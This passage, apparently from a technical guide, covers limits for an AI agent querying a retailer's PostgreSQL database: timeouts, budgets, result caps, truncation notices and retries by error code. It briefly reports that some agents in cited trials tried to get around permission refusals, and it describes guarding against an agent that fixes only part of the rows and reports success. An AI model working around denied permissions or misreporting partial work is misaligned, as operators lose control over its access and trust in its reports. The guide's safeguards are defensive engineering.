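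Between queries, the model has to process the result and choose the next step, which usually takes much longer than the queries themselves. Bogdanov and colleagues measured how long their agent took from question to answer on a test set of financial data. The median was about 10 seconds with their newest design and 135 seconds with an older design running on Claude Opus 4.1. With the older design, one question in twenty took more than 193 seconds. An agent that opened a transaction at the start and committed at the end would keep it open the whole time. Production agents can be idle for even longer. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, a 2026 study of agent workloads, reports long idle periods in live production sessions.

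An open transaction keeps its locks while it is idle. If an agent with the UPDATE permission changes an order and then takes 20 seconds to generate its next step, the web shop can't change that order for 20 seconds. Reading also takes a weak lock, which allows other reads and writes but blocks changes to the table's structure. If the agent reads `orders` on the main server and leaves its transaction open, a developer's command to add a column has to wait for that transaction to end, and every new query on `orders` has to wait behind the command. An agent that has only read data can therefore block the checkout. Bytebase, a company that makes database tools, recommends making schema changes from a separate account that waits at most 10 seconds for a lock. After that, the command is cancelled and the queries behind it can run.

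A long-running transaction also does slower harm by making busy tables grow. PostgreSQL's clean-up process cannot remove the old version of a changed row while an open transaction might still need to see it.

The idle limit ends the session after 5 seconds without a query, so an agent that ran a trivial query every 4 seconds would never trigger it. The transaction limit would end that session after 28 seconds.

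Keeping model steps out of transactions altogether is better. The refund agent reads in short transactions, then decides which rows to add while no transaction is open. It sends the new rows and the expected row count, 1,240, in one tool call. The database tool opens a transaction, adds the rows, checks the count against 1,240 and commits or rolls back, without waiting for the model. The disadvantage is that the tool has to check the refunds again before it commits, because they may have changed since the agent read them.

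### The slow join, step by step

Ten seconds into its run, the agent sends the join with the missing condition to the replica, and the harness starts its 30-second timer. The query gets its read locks within milliseconds, so it doesn't reach the lock timeout. The idle timer doesn't start because the query is still running. PostgreSQL cancels the query after 25 seconds, and the tool returns the error 5 seconds before the harness would time out.

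The model now takes 10 seconds to write another query. If it adds the missing condition, the join finishes in a few seconds and the task continues. If it sends the same query again, the run loses another 35 seconds. This could happen 17 times before the run reached 600 seconds, and the replica would run for 425 of those seconds without producing a usable result. None of the shorter limits prevents this, because each attempt stays within them.

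Without the statement limit, the transaction limit would end both the query and the connection at 28 seconds. Without either limit, the harness would time out at 30 seconds, and the query would stop only if the tool passed on the cancellation.

The lock limit helps when a correct query is blocked by a lock. Suppose the corrected query arrives while an administrator is changing the structure of `refunds`. The query has to wait, and after 3 seconds the model receives a lock error. With only a statement limit, the model would have waited another 22 seconds, received the same message as for the bad join, and might have rewritten a correct query. A replica can also cancel a correct query. If a change from the main server removes rows the query is still using, the replica delays the change for up to 30 seconds by default, then cancels the query. The error message contains "conflict with recovery",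 which a model may not recognise as a temporary problem.

The run limit can interrupt a task halfway, as the turn limit did in some of the trials by Kaya and colleagues. The retailer's harness doesn't start a tool call with less than 30 seconds left, and it includes the remaining time in every tool result so that the model can report unfinished work while it still has a turn.

### Limits that apply before the query runs

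A time limit stops a query only after the server has done up to 25 seconds of work, but the tool can reject some queries before they run. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command returns the plan for a query without running it, along with an estimated row count and a cost in arbitrary units. For the bad join, the planner multiplies the sizes of the two tables and predicts 80 trillion rows. A tool that rejects any plan with a step of more than a billion rows would catch this mistake in milliseconds. The tool must not use `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, which executes the statement to measure it.

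The planner is much less reliable on ordinary filters. Unless an administrator has set up extra statistics, it assumes that conditions on different columns are independent. Suppose 1% of the 2 million refunds come from one small town, and the same 1% have that town's postcode. For a query that filters on both, the planner expects 1% of 1%, or 200 rows, but there are 20,000. Some slow statements also have low cost estimates. For example, `SELECT pg_sleep(3600)` waits for an hour and has almost no estimated cost.

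Even a correct estimate of how much work a query requires doesn't reliably predict how long it will take. *Heuristic Search Space Partitioning for Low-Latency Multi-Tenant Cloud Queries* (2026) describes a cloud security platform on which the same query ran three times within five minutes under normal load. The plan and the data were the same each time, but the latency varied greatly because other customers' queries had pushed the data out of memory and the server had to read it from disk again.

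*Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) argues that cost optimisers cannot meaningfully predict the cost of a series of random probes, such as the many small speculative queries agents send to find out what a database contains. The paper gives no measurement to support this. The tool can still check each query by itself, but it can't add up the estimates in advance, because each query depends on what the model finds in the previous result.

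*Supporting Our AI Overlords*, the Berkeley paper that reported Neon's branching figures, proposes showing the estimate to the agent before the query runs, so that the agent can narrow its question, for example from the whole United States to California. The paper did not test this, but it is a sensible use of an imperfect estimate, because a wrong one adds one turn and doesn't block a legitimate query.

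Many cloud warehouses can give a firmer cost estimate because they charge for the data a query reads. Google's BigQuery offers a free dry run that returns the number of bytes a query would scan. It also accepts a byte limit for each query and refuses to run any query that would exceed it. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data agents on company-scale workflows, set this limit at 20 GiB. At the price it reports, $6.25 per TiB, a query at the limit would cost about 12 cents.

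A cap on bytes does not limit computation. BigQuery stores each column separately, so the join of all refunds with all orders might read only two columns of ID numbers. At 8 bytes per number, that is about 0.3 GiB, far below the cap, even if the query then has to produce trillions of pairs. The cap also doesn't account for the calls some queries make to a language model on each row. *A Query Engine for the Agents* (2026) notes that each call takes several seconds and costs real money.

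*Argo-Bench* capped the size of each query but not the number of queries an agent could send. Over 9,869 runs, the agents scanned 986 TiB, or roughly 100 GiB per run. Gemini 3.8 Flash spread its scans over 197 model calls, mostly in small queries of 0.7 GB each. These were about a thirtieth of the maximum size, so halving the cap would not have affected them.

Rate and concurrency limits restrict the number of queries. PostgreSQL can cap how many connections an account has open at once, and `ALTER ROLE refund_agent CONNECTION LIMIT 3` would limit the agent to three queries at a time, although one query can still use several processor cores. PostgreSQL has no built-in limit on queries per minute, so the harness or the tool has to count them. A plain count is crude because a lookup of column names counts the same as a scan of 40 million orders.

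A shorter statement timeout also reduces the number of connections that agents can tie up, because the average number of queries running at once is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they take. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, report that Uber's QueryGPT, a data agent for its staff, handles over 1.2 million interactive queries a month, or about one every two seconds. If each query took one second, a single connection would usually be enough. If each ran up to a 25-second limit, about 12 would be running at once on average, and more in office hours.

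A separate resource pool separates the agents' queries from those of other users. Redshift can divide its capacity between queues, each with its own timeout. On a single PostgreSQL server, a separate connection pool gives weaker protection because all sessions share the memory that holds recently used data. The cloud security platform had this problem. The retailer's replica has its own memory, so a broad query there can slow down only other agents and analysts.

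### How much load agents create

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* reports some of the earliest measurements of how many queries an agent sends. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model attempted 22 tasks twice each, and each task required data from two databases. The agent sent an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt. About seven of them explored tables and columns, four tried out part of the answer, and only 1.26 attempted the full answer. When the researchers added hints to the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38. Describing the tables in the prompt is therefore an easy way to reduce the number of queries.

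In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered each question 50 times independently. The researchers broke the 50 query plans into parts and found that the distinct parts often made up less than 10% to 20% of the total. The share is low partly because 50 attempts at one question will naturally read the same tables. The result applies to systems that run many agents on one task, and is weak evidence of how often a single agent repeats itself.

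*AgentSM* (2026) comes closer to that. It sampled 75 questions from Spider 2.0 Lite, a test set built on realistic company databases, and classified each of the agents' steps as exploring the database, running queries or checking answers. A standard coding agent kept sending exploratory queries and spent most of its steps examining the database's structure. An agent that could reuse records of earlier explorations avoided much of this work and answered more questions correctly. The retailer can get part of the benefit by storing the results of schema lookups in the harness. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* also found heavy repetition across requests in production, and storing tool results avoided many outside calls. Stored results can go out of date, which is a bigger problem for refunds than for column names.

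The most recent figures come from *Argo-Bench*, whose agents ran up $6,160 in warehouse charges and $14,502 in model charges. The warehouse made up 92% of the cost of a run with GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, and 15% with Claude Opus 5.5. A task with Luna cost 6 cents in model charges but 70 cents in total. Warehouse charges for three other inexpensive models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, were $0.94 to $1.63 per task, compared with $0.82 for Opus, because the cheaper models sent more queries and solved fewer tasks. An operator who switches to a cheaper model may therefore pay more for the database, and a budget that counts only model charges won't show the increase.

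### A budget for the whole run

Every query can stay within its own limit while the total keeps growing, so the harness also needs to track each run's total usage. It can count model turns, queries, seconds of database time and dollars. The retailer allows 120 seconds of database time per run, which would stop the agent with the bad join during its fifth attempt, less than three minutes into the run. If the agent starts other agents, they have to share its allowance.

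A tight budget can reduce accuracy. The Berkeley researchers found that success rates rose by 14% to 70% as models made more attempts. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) compared ways of using GPT-5.4-mini to answer questions about real hospital data. A simple agent used 6.3 model calls per question and got 42.9% right. Running it six times and picking the best answer took 39.1 calls and raised this to 51.1%. The paper's method, which stores and reuses what each query establishes, reached 55.2% with 36 calls. A limit of ten calls per question would have ruled out both of the more accurate methods.

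Long runs can also be a sign that an agent is not making progress. In *Argo-Bench*, 41% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's scans went to tasks on which it scored less than 5 out of 100, while 56% of Opus's warehouse spending went to tasks it solved completely. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that answer questions about patient records in conversation with a simulated user, and the best model succeeded less often in longer conversations. Harder questions probably explain some of that. A budget that stops a run after several queries with no new information would fit this evidence better than a low fixed limit, although none of these studies tested such a budget.

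### Choosing the numbers

Published systems use similar limits. Lee, Kim and Hwang stopped each query after 25 seconds on both PostgreSQL and SQLite. Neo4j's MCP server stops a read after 30 seconds unless the operator changes the setting. Kaya and colleagues limited each task to ten minutes. Lee, Chay and colleagues allowed 30 agent actions per conversation. Their agents used about 18 on average for the harder type of question, counting both tool calls and messages to the user. None of the publications compares its limit with alternatives, so these numbers are reasonable starting points but may not be the best values.

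A time limit copied from another system can be much too short. On the cloud security platform, the slowest 5% of queries routinely took more than 60 seconds. A 25-second limit there would have cancelled a large share of legitimate work.

The retailer can base a time limit on how long queries take on its own server. Suppose it logs 10,000 queries by its analysts on the replica over a period that includes busy hours and the end of a month. Half of them finish within 0.4 seconds, 95% within 6 seconds and 99% within 14 seconds. Thirty take longer than 25 seconds, and 12 of those take longer than 60.

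A limit of 25 seconds would have cancelled 0.3% of this work. The share of tasks affected would be larger, because an agent sends many queries per task. With 13 queries, close to the average in the Berkeley experiment, about 4% of tasks would lose at least one legitimate query if delays occur at random. At 14 seconds the figure would be 12%. Raising the limit to 60 seconds would let 18 of the 30 slow queries finish, but a runaway query could then occupy the replica for more than twice as long, and the limits on the tool call and the run would also have to rise. The retailer keeps 25 seconds and looks at the 30 slow queries individually. If most are month-end reports that the agent has no reason to run, the limit would disrupt even fewer of its tasks. If the agent does need one of them, the retailer can offer it as a separate tool with a longer limit.

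The lock limit is based instead on how long ordinary transactions hold their locks. If nearly all of the shop's transactions finish within half a second, a query that has waited 3 seconds for a lock is probably stuck behind something unusual.

The retailer should repeat these measurements as the data grows. Once the limit is in force, the log no longer shows how long the slowest queries would have taken, because the engine cancels them all at 25 seconds. The retailer should therefore count cancelled queries separately and rerun a sample of them under a longer limit at a quiet time. The limit is too short if many of them finish in 30 or 40 seconds, but it is cancelling the right queries if they are still running after ten minutes.

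## Limiting the data returned to the model

A query can finish well within its time limit and still return far more data than the model can use. If the refund agent runs `SELECT * FROM refunds`, PostgreSQL can start sending all 2 million rows almost at once. At 60 characters per row, that is 120 million characters, or roughly 30 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads), far too much for the context window. The retailer has to decide where to cut the result and what to tell the model about the cut.

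### Three separate caps

The engine produces rows, the database tool fetches them, and the model receives text. A cap can apply at each step, and people often use "the row limit" to mean different caps. The table gives the retailer's caps.

| Cap | What enforces it | Retailer's value | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows the database produces | The engine, through a LIMIT in the query | 201 rows | The server, but only for some queries |
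| Rows the tool fetches | The database tool, through a cursor | 201 rows | The network and the tool's memory |
| Text the model receives | The tool or the harness | 8,000 characters | The context window |

The retailer's tool wraps the agent's query in another one, `SELECT * FROM (...) AS q LIMIT 201`, so the limit applies even if the agent wrote no LIMIT or a much larger one.

The cap on fetched rows is easy to get wrong because many PostgreSQL client libraries load the whole result into memory before the program asks for its first row. A tool that runs the query normally and then keeps 201 rows has already received all 2 million. It needs a server-side cursor, which leaves the result on the server and sends rows in batches on request. The tool then doesn't have to rewrite the agent's query, but PostgreSQL plans the query as if the client will fetch about a tenth of the result, rather than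 only 201 rows.

Limiting the number of rows doesn't reliably limit the amount of text. Two hundred rows with an ID, a count and an amount take up about 3,400 characters, while a single row containing a customer's email thread could take up 50,000. Neo4j's server therefore measures each result in tokens and cuts it at a limit set by the operator, which is 8,000 in the example configuration. It also removes any list of 128 or more items. Such lists are usually embeddings, long series of numbers used for similarity searches, which a language model can't interpret.

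Published systems often return far more rows from a query than they show the model. Lee and colleagues capped query results at 10,000 rows, then cut the text to 8,000 characters for their hospital data and 4,000 for another test set. At 40 characters per row, 8,000 characters hold 200 rows, or 2% of the row cap, so the text cap determined how much of any large result the model saw. Ijaz's system returns at most 50 rows to the user by default, but shows the model only three of them when it repairs a query. An operator who reads "50 rows returned" in the log of such a system could easily overestimate how much data the model saw.

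### Why a LIMIT does not always save work

For `SELECT * FROM refunds LIMIT 201`, PostgreSQL reads 201 rows and stops. If the agent adds `ORDER BY amount DESC`, PostgreSQL has to find the 201 largest refunds. Without an index on `amount` (a sorted list of values that points to the rows), it must read all 2 million rows. With the index, it can stop after reading 201 entries.

Grouping usually has the same effect as sorting. In the query for double payments, the second payment for a return could be in the last row of the table, so the engine normally reads all the March refunds before it can send the first result. A LIMIT therefore hardly reduces the engine's work, although it does shorten the answer.

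A LIMIT also may not stop a search early when few rows match. If only 60 rows in the table match, the engine never reaches 201 and searches to the end. Sometimes a LIMIT even makes a query slower, because the planner uses an in-order index scan that would be fast if enough matches came early, but they are near the end. On an ordinary BigQuery table, a LIMIT doesn't reduce the bytes that Google charges for. The retailer still needs its statement timeout and cost limits, whatever caps it puts on results.

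### Which rows arrive, and whether there are more

Without an ORDER BY, a database may return any 201 of the matching rows, and may return different ones the next time. PostgreSQL often returns rows in the order they are stored on disk, which tends to put older rows first. An agent judging the refunds from such a result might see only those from the first days of March.

The order also determines what the agent can conclude. A list that starts with the largest amounts helps find the worst cases but can't be used to estimate an average. Rows with the same value in the sort column still come back in arbitrary order, so the tool needs to end the ORDER BY with a unique column such as `return_id`. Sorting can take a lot of database resources, as noted above, but without it there is no way to tell which part of the result the model received.

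The retailer's tool shows the model at most 200 rows but fetches up to 201. If there is a 201st row, the tool drops it and marks the result as incomplete. If the tool fetched only 200 rows, it couldn't distinguish a result of exactly 200 rows from one of 2 million. This adds at most one row to each fetch and avoids a second query.

The extra row shows only that the total is at least 201. To get the exact total, the tool can run a separate `COUNT(*)`, or the query can include `COUNT(*) OVER ()`, which attaches the full count to every row before the LIMIT applies. Either way, the engine has to find all the matching rows. This adds little work to the double-payments query, since the engine has to build all the groups anyway. For a simple filter on 40 million orders, counting could take much longer than fetching the first 200 rows, and the tool may have to report only "more than 200".

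The check fails if the agent writes its own `LIMIT 200`. The tool then receives only 200 rows and would mark the result as complete, even though the agent's LIMIT had cut it short. A tool that parses the query can add a warning when the number of rows equals the agent's LIMIT.

### Cutting between records

A text cap that only counts characters can damage the data it lets through. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this in their own agent, which reads recordings of operating-system activity to find the program that caused a fault. The agent's harness converted each tool result to JSON, a text format made of named fields, and discarded everything after a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut result became invalid JSON. There was plenty of room for the missing text, since the largest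 prompt filled only 5.75% of the context window.

Truncation always removed the fields at the end because the JSON listed its fields in a fixed order. Among truncated results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%. In a recording from a real deployment, the harness delivered 30 of the 118 records in an early list and none of the 128 in a later one.

The agent also diagnosed only 0 to 24 of 60 faults whose evidence lay in the late field, compared with 40 to 55 of 60 when the evidence came early. This is only a correlation, since the two kinds of fault may differ in difficulty. Sehgal and colleagues therefore repaired the harness, then put the faulty cut back and changed nothing else. They ran each version 15 times on faults with early evidence. In one version, they reversed the order of the fields so that the cut would remove that evidence.

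| Version | Correct diagnoses | Median tool calls | Median computations | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut between records | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | baseline |
| Cut at a fixed length | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | +5% |
| Cut at a fixed length, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | +14% |

Accuracy didn't fall, contrary to the prediction for the reversed version, but the agent made 28% and 43% more tool calls. It could still find the culprit because that program was the busiest in the recording and appeared near the top of every table the agent computed. On the deployment recording, where the culprit didn't stand out, the agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the faulty cut. These samples are too small to show whether the faulty cut reduces accuracy, and the study covers only one harness and one model.

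A double refund is more like the culprit that didn't stand out, because it appears as one row in one result, and if that row is missing, nothing else is likely to lead the agent to it. I therefore expect a bad cut to reduce a database agent's accuracy more than it did in the controlled test, though nobody has measured this.

The safe way to shorten a result is to drop whole records. The tool adds rows to the text one at a time, stops before the row that would exceed the cap, and counts the rows it left out. When Sehgal and colleagues replayed 864 recorded results, this method broke none of them, while cutting at a fixed length broke every result over the limit. If a result contains several lists, each needs a share of the space. If a single record is too long, the tool can shorten its longest values, mark where it did so, and keep every column.

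The rule matters even more for plain comma-separated text than for JSON, because a truncated row can look complete. If the cap cuts off the row `4821907,2,149.90`, the model may receive `4821907,2,14` and interpret it as a refund of 14 euros.

Developers can't assume that their framework limits the data a tool returns to the model. In a survey of seven agent frameworks, Sehgal and colleagues found two general-purpose functions that cut text by position. One, in LangChain's core library, keeps the first 500 characters of a tool's output. The other, in smolagents, deletes the middle of any text longer than 20,000 characters. Three of the frameworks don't cut tool output at all, so a large result can fill the context window. Only one function in the survey, for shell commands, cut output by whole lines and reported that it had done so.

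### How the wording of a result changes the answer

Even a correctly applied result limit can mislead the model if the tool doesn't mention that it left out matches. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When someone asked for documents from 1920, the search tool fetched at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. The search worked correctly, but the code that turned its result into text had no access to the total.

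To measure the effect, Jeffries wrote 40 test cases, each with a real tool result worded two ways, one that left out an important fact and one that included it. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered every case five times in each wording, for a total of 1,200 runs. The cases covered four kinds of omission. The main results come from the 32 cases that Jeffries had not used to adjust the grading.

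| What the original wording left out | Unsupported claims, original wording | Unsupported claims, full wording |
|---|---|---|
| The result list was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| The tool had searched only part of the text | 100% | 8% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

For incomplete lists, the graders marked an answer as unsupported only if it gave 20 as the total for the whole archive. They accepted "the search returned 20 documents", which is true but easy to misunderstand.

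A second model that checks the answer doesn't solve the problem if it reads the same text. Jeffries gave three models a false answer for each case and asked whether the tool's output supported it. For the first three rows of the table, they accepted the false answer in all 90 verdicts with the original wording and rejected it in all 90 with the full wording. A separate test used 46 false answers that agents had written, and asked the checkers whether each answer was correct instead of whether the output supported it. This brought no improvement, as the checkers accepted 98% of the answers. They rejected every answer only when they also received the missing facts.

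The full wording combined facts with instructions. For the 1920 search, it gave the total and the number of missing documents, and added that the page was "not exhaustive". In other cases, it included explicit instructions about what not to tell the user. The experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the instructions. Jeffries also chose cases with known defects, and the models had to answer from one result without searching again, so the percentages don't show how often a working agent makes these mistakes.

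The result for IDs suggests that labels are not a reliable way to prevent mix-ups. Nearly every document number in the archive was also a valid number for an unrelated page scan, and the models kept using document numbers as scan numbers even when the text labeled them correctly. The retailer could have the same problem if it numbers both refunds and returns from 1. A refund ID used as a return ID would then match a real return, and the database would accept it. Giving the two kinds of ID different formats would be safer than labeling them, because the tool can check the format.

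### Writing a truncation notice

A notice can also tell the agent how to get the rest. In 600 published runs of coding agents, Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, found that the harness had cut 518 of 56,164 tool outputs. In 468 of these cases the harness added advice, such as narrowing the search, and the agent's next action was a narrower query 76.9% of the time. In the other 50 the harness only marked the cut, and the agent narrowed its query 44.0% of the time. No agent repeated the same command.

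Nobody assigned the two kinds of notice at random, so part of the difference may come from the tasks or harnesses in which each appeared. The runs also don't show whether the agents recovered the information they needed. Still, advice costs one line of text, and the evidence points in its favour. This is the notice the retailer's tool returns with the list of double payments:

```text
INCOMPLETE RESULT: rows 1-200 of 1240, in order of return_id.
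1040 matching rows are not in this text. All values are complete.
Read from the replica at 2026-04-02 10:14:05.
Do not give totals or write corrections based on these 200 rows alone.
For a count or a sum, use COUNT or SUM in the query.
For the next rows, add: AND return_id > 4821907
```

The first three lines contain facts and the last three contain instructions. The notice comes before the rows because if the harness, for example, truncates the text again, it will probably remove the end. If the tool doesn't know the total, the first line becomes "the first 200 rows of more than 200" and the second line leaves out the number. A complete result also needs a line, such as "Complete result: 37 rows", so that the model can distinguish it from a truncated result whose notice is missing.

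The notice can also disappear later in the run. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to save space, in which the harness replaces the text of old tool results with a short placeholder. If the placeholder reads only "200 rows", the agent may later treat 200 as the total, so the harness should copy the first line of the notice into the placeholder.

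### What a partial result proves

The notice works only if the model reads it correctly. Xiaofei Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, proposes that the database system also attach a result descriptor, a record that a program can check. It contains the rows the system delivered, the total if known (or a lower bound), the sort order, any approximation, and the version of the data the query read.

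A full result is possible if it includes all the delivered rows and agrees with every fact in the descriptor. The partial result proves any statement that is true of every possible full result, refutes any that is false of every one, and leaves the rest undecided.

Suppose the agent has received 200 of the 1,240 double payments, and 60 of those 200 are above 100 euros. Any number of the remaining 1,040 could also be above 100 euros, so the agent can conclude only that the total is between 60 and 60 + 1,040 = 1,100. In general, if a tool returns r of n rows and k of those r rows meet a condition, the number that meet it in the full result is between k and k + (n − r).

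These 200 rows have the lowest return numbers, which probably belong to the oldest returns, so the share of such payments among them (60 of 200, or 30%) isn't a fair basis for estimating the number in the full result. A random sample with the same share would give a fair estimate of about 372.

The same method gives limits for other quantities. The largest of the 200 amounts in the table is 480 euros, their total is 18,400 euros, and the retailer never pays more than 500 euros on one refund.

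| Quantity in the full result | If the total of 1,240 is known | If the tool knows only that there are more than 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Double payments | exactly 1,240 | at least 201 |
| Double payments above 100 euros | 60 to 1,100 | at least 60 |
| Largest amount | 480 to 500 euros | 480 to 500 euros |
| Sum of the amounts | 18,400 to 538,400 euros | at least 18,400 euros |
| Double payments to customers in Belgium, if none is among the 200 | 0 to 1,040 | unknown |

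Sorting can narrow the range a great deal. If the query had sorted the payments by amount, largest first, and only the first 60 of the 200 rows were above 100 euros, every later payment would be 100 euros or less, including those the agent had not seen. The true number would therefore be exactly 60.

Zhang argues that a program should apply these rules before an answer or a write goes out, since a consumer that is free to ignore a condition will ignore it. At the retailer, the harness stores the descriptor of each result. If the agent tries to add 200 adjustments based on a list with a recorded total of 1,240, the harness rejects the write and returns both numbers. This would stop the agent from correcting only some of the double payments and reporting success.

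The descriptor has to follow the data through later steps. If the agent saves the 200 rows and counts them with a script, the script prints 60 with no indication that rows are missing. Zhang gives rules for carrying the limits through filters, sums and other operations, but joins are difficult because one missing row can match many rows in another table, so there is often no useful upper limit. Computing an exact total can also take as much work as running the original query. Zhang's paper is a proposal and doesn't test how much the descriptor would improve an agent's answers.

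### Aggregating, paging or saving to a file

The best way to avoid a truncated result is often to request less data. If finance wants to know how many double payments were above 100 euros, the agent can put the condition and the count in the SQL query. The database then checks all 1,240 double payments and returns one row, which fits under any cap, so the agent doesn't have to work out a range from a partial result. The database also counts rows more reliably than the model does.

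The agent can even write the corrections without reading the whole list:

```sql
INSERT INTO adjustments (return_id, amount)
SELECT return_id, SUM(amount) - MAX(amount)
FROM refunds
WHERE paid_at >= '2026-03-01' AND paid_at < '2026-04-01'
GROUP BY return_id
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

The model receives a few examples and the total, while the engine handles all 1,240 rows, so the model can't skip or miscopy an ID. However, a cap on returned data doesn't limit how many rows a statement writes. If a mistake made the statement above match 100,000 returns, it would still run. The tool therefore still needs its row-count check before it commits.

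Paging suits tasks that require the model to read every row, such as sorting customer complaints by subject. The tool should continue from the last ID it returned, as in the notice above. The alternative, `OFFSET 200`, makes the engine produce and discard the first 200 rows, and the agent may miss a row or see one twice if the data changes between pages. At 200 rows per page, reading the double payments would take seven calls.

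When a tool returns results in pages, agents may not request any page after the first. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined the logs of a program that passes results from project trackers and similar services to coding agents. For one tool, 37% of results exceeded 8,000 tokens, yet the logs contained no request for a second page. The finding did not hold in two other sets of logs from outside teams, so it isn't general, but operators should still check whether agents use paging before relying on it.

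The first page therefore has to contain what the agent needs, but where on the page it appears seems to matter less. Petrova and colleagues gave five models lists of files and asked which file contained the code relevant to a problem. Every list included the right file. A better sorting method raised the share of lists with that file at the top from 50% to at least 70%. The models' accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in either direction, and the change was not statistically significant for any model.

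A third option is to save the full result to a file and give the model a short preview and the file's location. This keeps the data complete, takes up little of the context window, and lets the agent search the result or process it with a script. But the model has only the preview unless it opens the file.

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of returning a simulator's report to an agent. The agents ran a geochemistry simulator to answer 158 multiple-choice questions and received its report either as text in the tool result or as a file with a table of contents. When the report was a file, three GPT models did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. They often answered instead from a second file that they had told the simulator to write, which held the same values with more digits. In one run, GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in that second file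 and chose 2.750, although the report gave the correct answer, 2.751. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not open the report in about a tenth of its runs.

The loss of accuracy depended on the model. To isolate it, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after a finished simulation and continued the same run twice, once with the report in the tool result and once with the report in a file. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the tool result and 61.8% with the file. GPT-5.4 also skipped the report but showed no clear overall loss.

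An instruction that named the report as the authoritative source almost eliminated the skipping, and the agents then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they saw the right value. Telling them to round correctly didn't help. Putting the report in the tool result whenever it fitted within 100,000 characters worked about as well as naming the file. The questions were unusually sensitive to the last digit, so the size of the loss may not apply to databases. But a database agent could make a similar mistake by answering from a 200-row preview when the complete list is in a file next to it.

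Fan and colleagues found a related problem in coding agents. Their harness could move old tool results out of the context window and give the model a tool to retrieve them. The models rarely used the tool, and accuracy was no higher than when the harness deleted the results.

The retailer's tool therefore returns small results in full and calculates totals in SQL. It saves a result to a file only when a script or a person needs all the rows, and its notice then identifies that file as the complete version. For the refund task, the tool saves the list of 1,240 double payments for someone in finance to review and returns the first 200 to the model.

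### Choosing the size of the caps

A small cap saves tokens on each result but can cost more overall if the agent has to query again. In Kumar's 600 runs, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs, while the average size of tool outputs accounted for only 4%. Some of this is true by definition, since the cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its turns. But each extra turn also makes the model reprocess the earlier text, so a cap that saves 1,000 tokens and causes two more queries probably raises the total cost. The extra calls in the experiment by Sehgal and colleagues are consistent with this.

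A large cap becomes harmful as results accumulate. Fan and colleagues compared context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and found that removing or summarising old text helped most in the smallest window, mainly because it prevented runs from failing when the window was full. If the retailer's agent makes 13 queries and every result reaches the cap of 8,000 characters, the results total about 26,000 tokens. That would nearly fill a 32,000-token window but leave plenty of room in a 128,000-token one.

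Most results are much smaller than the cap. In each group of runs that Kumar analysed, at least 90% of outputs had fewer than 1,300 tokens, so a cap of 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, would not have shortened them. Those runs used coding agents with tools designed to return short outputs, and database results may be longer. The retailer can log the size of each result before cutting it and count how often the agent repeats a query because of the cap. If that happens often for one kind of query, raising the cap for that kind or adding a separate tool that returns a summary would help more than raising the cap for all queries.

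These caps don't protect confidential data. An agent limited to 200 rows per query can still read all 2 million refunds in 10,000 queries, or use a single query to pick out the 200 rows that matter most. If the agent doesn't need customers' names and addresses, the retailer should remove its permission to read those columns.

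## Retrying a query that failed

When a tool call returns an error from PostgreSQL itself, the outcome is usually known. PostgreSQL undoes any statement that ends in an error, so a failed INSERT leaves no rows behind and the agent can safely try again. Retrying helps with only some errors, such as a deadlock, which usually clears within seconds. A query with a misspelled column name will fail every time. The next section covers writes whose confirmation never arrived.

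### Sorting errors by their code

PostgreSQL attaches a five-character code, the SQLSTATE, to every error. The list of codes published by PostgreSQL recommends that programs test the code and not the message text, which can change between versions and appear in other languages. The first two characters give the class of error and the last three the specific condition. The retailer's database tool uses these rules:

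| Failure | Code | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error, missing column, missing table | 42601, 42703, 42P01 | The model revises the query |
| Deadlock, serialization failure | 40P01, 40001 | The tool reruns the whole transaction |
| Too many connections, server starting up, connection refused | 53300, 57P03, often no code | The tool waits and repeats the statement |
| Rate limit at a hosted database | HTTP 429 | The tool waits longer and repeats the statement |
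| Lock timeout | 55P03 | The tool waits and repeats the transaction once |
| Statement timeout | 57014 | The model narrows the query, and the tool rejects an identical one |
| Permission denied, write in a read-only session | 42501, 25006 | The agent stops trying that action |
| Earlier error in the same transaction | 25P02 | The tool rolls back and deals with the earlier error |

A tool can't choose an action from the error class alone, because permission errors share class 42 with syntax errors. If it checked only the first two characters of the code, it would prompt the model to revise a query that the account has no right to run. The model might then look for a way around the refusal, as some agents did in the trials by Kaya and colleagues. A permission error should therefore end the attempt, but the agent can continue the task if it can finish without that table.

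PostgreSQL returns code 57014 both when a query times out and when an administrator cancels it by hand. The tool can tell the two apart by checking whether 25 seconds had passed. When a replica cancels a query because of a "conflict with recovery", the code is normally 40001, which the tool already handles.

Some failures have no error code. Psycopg, the usual Python library for PostgreSQL, fills in the details of an error only if the server sent them, and a server that is down sends nothing. If the connection breaks during a read, the tool can repeat the read.

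### Rolling back before the next attempt

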